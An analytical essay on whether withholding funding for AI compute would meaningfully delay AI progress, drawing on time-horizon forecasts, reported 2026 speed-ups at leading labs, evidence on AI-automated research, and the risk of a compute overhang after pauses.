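Funders would find it hard even to halve a developer's stock of chips, because the chips it already owns keep working. Suppose a developer has a million chips and plans to buy 1.5 million more this year. Its backers provide only half the money, so it buys 750,000 and ends the year with 1.75 million instead of 2.5 million. That is 30% fewer than planned, a delay of less than two months at tenfold yearly growth. The developer still has 75% more chips than it started with. If its backers then paid for only 600,000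 chips a year, the number it bought the year before the cut, its total would keep rising until it began to retire its oldest chips.

Someone who wants a long delay should therefore care less about the size of a cut than about how many years it lasts.

### Forecasts under slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to AI agents. They measured progress by time horizon, a yardstick from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that it completes half the time. Their argument has three steps:

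1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute.
2. Researchers improve their methods by running experiments, and good ideas get harder to find. They can keep up a steady rate of improvement only if the compute for experiments keeps growing.
3. The growth rate of effective compute therefore rises and falls with the growth rate of physical compute, and so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

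From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. Under the model, they would have doubled every fourteen months if compute had grown half as fast.

This is harsher than the last row of the table above. In that example, freezing spending removes about three quarters of the doublings in physical compute. If research slowed in proportion, algorithmic efficiency would grow by a factor of only 1.3 a year, and the thousandfold gain would take 12 years.

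Whitfill and colleagues checked the theory against two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same methods but differ in compute. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, as the theory requires, although the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They estimate that a thousandfold gain in effective compute would make a model's time horizon about 23 times as long. They don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

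The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that basis, models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implied. If the models have to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. The delay grows with task length and required reliability because models reach the harder levels later, so more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If each extra doubling of compute also helps less than the last, the delay to week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

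The forecast assumes that compute, not research labour, limits progress. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers could make a large difference, because they might improve their own methods without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues exclude that possibility and say their model holds only until it happens.

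### What changed in 2026

AI has since improved faster than in either of their scenarios. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours when the answers were checkable. At that pace, models would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in under ten months. If a funding cut immediately halved the pace, they would take about 19 months, so the cut would delay this milestone by nine or ten months.

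Earlier forecasts gave reasons to expect both slower and faster growth in time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that limits on compute would slow growth somewhat, but also that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which they now have. An online post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a sizeable share of their compute on reinforcement learning, but it had not slowed by November.

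Measured rates can replace the invented ones in the first table, though they come from different periods and are not fully consistent. Training compute has grown by a factor of about 4.4 a year and the cost of the largest training runs by about 2.4, which implies that compute per dollar has grown by about 1.8 a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, with a range of about 2 to 37.

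These rates describe the years up to 2025. METR found that since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on a broad index of tests have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. If the index rises by the same amount with each doubling of effective compute, the extra speed must have come from algorithmic efficiency growing about fortyfold a year. Such a startlingly high figure is a good reason to treat the second row below as a rough guide.

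| Time to a thousandfold gain | Spending keeps growing | Spending frozen, research unaffected | Spending frozen, research slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates up to 2025 | 2.5 years | 3.7 years | 6.2 years |
| With Anthropic's speed-up | 1.3 years | 1.6 years | 3.3 years |

At the older rates, a freeze delays the gain by about one to nearly four years. With the speed-up, the delay is three months to two years. But each month of delay holds back more progress than it used to, so a short delay could still matter to people who need the time for safety research.

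### What drove the speed-up

The freeze could delay AI development by three months or two years, depending on whether developers could keep improving their methods as quickly without more compute. The evidence on this differs among three leading companies.

METR attributed most of the acceleration in AI R&D at Anthropic to AI itself, after four of its researchers spent 11 weeks there. Outsiders cannot check much of their reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) said the assessment "is missing too much".

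In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text (lower is better). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Pachocki wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this came mostly from long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent from automation. If that is right, money invested years ago is still producing results, and a funding cut today would mainly delay the models of a few years from now.

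Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.70. A model at 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's systems began solving important open problems in mathematics, would reach 0.70 in about five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one. The difference between the rates may be exaggerated. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that from 2023 to late 2025 OpenAI improved its models almost entirely in later stages of training, and perplexity does not capture those gains. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the sudden bend in the graph is a measurement artefact, though Zvi doubts it.

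Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. The company's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, was more enthusiastic in a late November interview, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

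There is reasonable evidence that compute still mattered at two of the three companies. The case that AI did most of the work rests largely on evidence the public cannot see.

### Whether AI researchers could replace the missing money

Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company's progress had only roughly doubled. The employees may have overestimated the benefit. Another possible reason for the gap is that much of research consists of waiting for experiments.

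A research project might take ten days, five for people to plan it and write the code and five for the chips to run it. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast, their part takes ten hours and the whole project takes about 5.4 days, which is 1.85 times as fast as before. With half the compute, the chips would need ten days instead of five, and the project would take 10.4 days, slightly longer than it took with all the compute and no AI help.

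In this example, AI researchers make compute more valuable but cannot replace it. OpenAI has similarly said that compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). However, METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

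AI could also save compute by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight research problems. A model or a human expert decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI programmer ran them on a single chip, with up to 40 hours of chip time per attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best expert attempt on each problem, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

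A developer that became 2.3 times as efficient could in principle lose more than half its compute for experiments and learn just as much. But Jaffe and Sherburn ran one experiment at a time, so their result shows that a model can finish in less than half the time on the same hardware, not that a laboratory could manage with half the hardware. Their problems also gave quick, clear feedback, so the result may not apply to research that lacks it. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the compute used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.

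Models have done worse at inventing new training methods, which a developer short of chips would need. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that two models, each with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, failed to find a method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

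Judgement seems to be part of the problem. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a trial in which agents worked for six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both results, and the agents left more than half of their model-use budget unspent. METR similarly asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

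AI agents that do research cost money too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. That is $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, though OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. This suggests that the agents could make up for a moderate cut in compute, but that few researchers would give up most of their compute to keep them.

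AI agents have offered the best value on small budgets. METR compared what people and AI models spent to speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the models were cheaper only on budgets up to, at most, $3,300. Better models have since come out, so the limit may now be higher.

The case for withholding money would be much weaker if recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, could continue on a fixed stock of chips. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that this process would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. If his estimate is right, AI systems doing research would shorten the delay from a funding cut without eliminating it. If the process does become strong enough,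 a cut made afterwards would come too late to do much.

### Compute overhang

A delay may also disappear after the restriction ends if there is a compute overhang, meaning unused computing capacity or untried methods that let developers catch up suddenly.

If governments banned large training runs for two years but did not cut funding, chipmakers would keep building factories, developers would keep filling data centres, and researchers would keep testing ideas on small models. At tenfold yearly growth, developers would have a hundred times as much effective compute when the ban ended as when it began. They would train one enormous model and soon be back on the old trend. The public would see a sudden jump, without the intermediate models that would have shown what was coming. This is a serious objection to pauses that restrict only training.

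Pachocki's proposal could have this problem. He wants developers to agree not to go beyond certain levels of perplexity until they can better understand and monitor their models. Unless the agreement also covered hardware, companies could keep buying chips while they waited at the limit.

A funding cut leaves less of an overhang because nobody makes the extra chips. If spending froze for two years, under the illustrative growth rates developers would end up with 6.25 (2.5 × 2.5) times less physical compute than they had planned. How much of the delay lasts depends on what happens after the freeze.

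| After a two-year freeze | Lasting delay |
|---|---|
| Developers buy all the missing compute at once | Almost none |
| Growth resumes at the old rate, without catching up | About 9 months |
| The same, but research also slowed during the freeze | About 15 months |

Even in the last case, two years without growth in spending would delay AI development by well under two years, because chips and methods would keep improving.

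How fast developers could catch up depends on what the freeze had interrupted. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that it takes almost no time to rent chips, about six months to buy them, one to two years to build a data centre, two to three to build a very large one with its power supply, and four to five to build an advanced chip factory. Even if investors had saved their money during the freeze, they could not buy chips from factories that had not been built. A brief cut might leave enough idle equipment for a quick recovery, while one long enough to cancel factories could hold developers back for years after the money returned.

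Lost research is harder to assess. Published methods survive a cut, and researchers can take their knowledge to another employer, as James and Janet Baker did with speech recognition. But some staff would leave the field, and later funding could not fully make up for the experiments they never ran. Each round of experiments builds on the results of the last. Jaffe and Sherburn note that a bigger cluster allows more experiments in each round, while a longer project allows more rounds. A laboratory that missed two years of research could run many experiments at once when its funding returned, but it would still have to wait for the results of each round before planning the next.
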